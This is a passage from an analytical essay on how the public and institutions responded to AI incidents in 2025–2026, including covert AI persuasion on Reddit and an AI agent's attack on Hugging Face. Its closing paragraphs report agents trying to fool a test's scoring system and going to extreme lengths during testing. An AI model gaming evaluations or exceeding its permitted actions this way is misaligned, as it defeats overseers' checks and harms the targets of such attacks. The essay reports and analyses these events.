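Hackenburg and colleagues published their persuasion experiments in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that any company paused training or any legislature opened an inquiry in response. The tests Amodei proposed in November focus on biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control over AI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Persuasion is not on that list, though regulators might treat some forms of it as a loss of control.

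The comparison is unfair, although it fits the view that people find it harder to coordinate against persuasion. The experiments broke no rules, so people had no violation to resist. They also only demonstrated a capability, whereas the Hugging Face attack had a victim.

A closer comparison is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there to test how well the comments changed minds. When members found out in April 2025, many were furious. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

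Here too, people reacted only after disclosure, since the comments had gone unnoticed for months. But the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had consented to the experiment, so people could object to these breaches without agreeing on whether the persuasion itself was wrong. An AI company that persuaded its own users in ordinary conversations might not break any such rule.

### Other explanations for the reactions

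AI systems grew more capable throughout the year, which could have alarmed people even without a breach. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind some recent encryption standards. No system had crossed a line, and experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers still formed an emergency group to review it.

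Some of the proposals were also made before the public knew about the breaches. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved too slowly to keep up with AI. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack, Hassabis proposed a body to test the most advanced models. The breaches may still have helped these ideas gain support.

Hacking was already a crime, so people did not have to invent a limit or agree on what it meant. The reactions therefore can't show how well a new rule for AI, such as a ban on systems their operators cannot switch off, would work. Existing law did leave some questions open. Australia, for example, was still examining whether the Medicare breach had broken its laws.

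None of the incidents seems to have been an attempt to seize power. OpenAI (2026) said its models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

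Those who responded also faced far less danger than people who resist a ruler. OpenAI's agents did not control the police, and Hawley risked nothing as serious as prison by writing to Altman. Most of those who responded were executives, legislators and officials, who could find out what their colleagues thought much more easily than 200,000 residents deciding whether to face the police.
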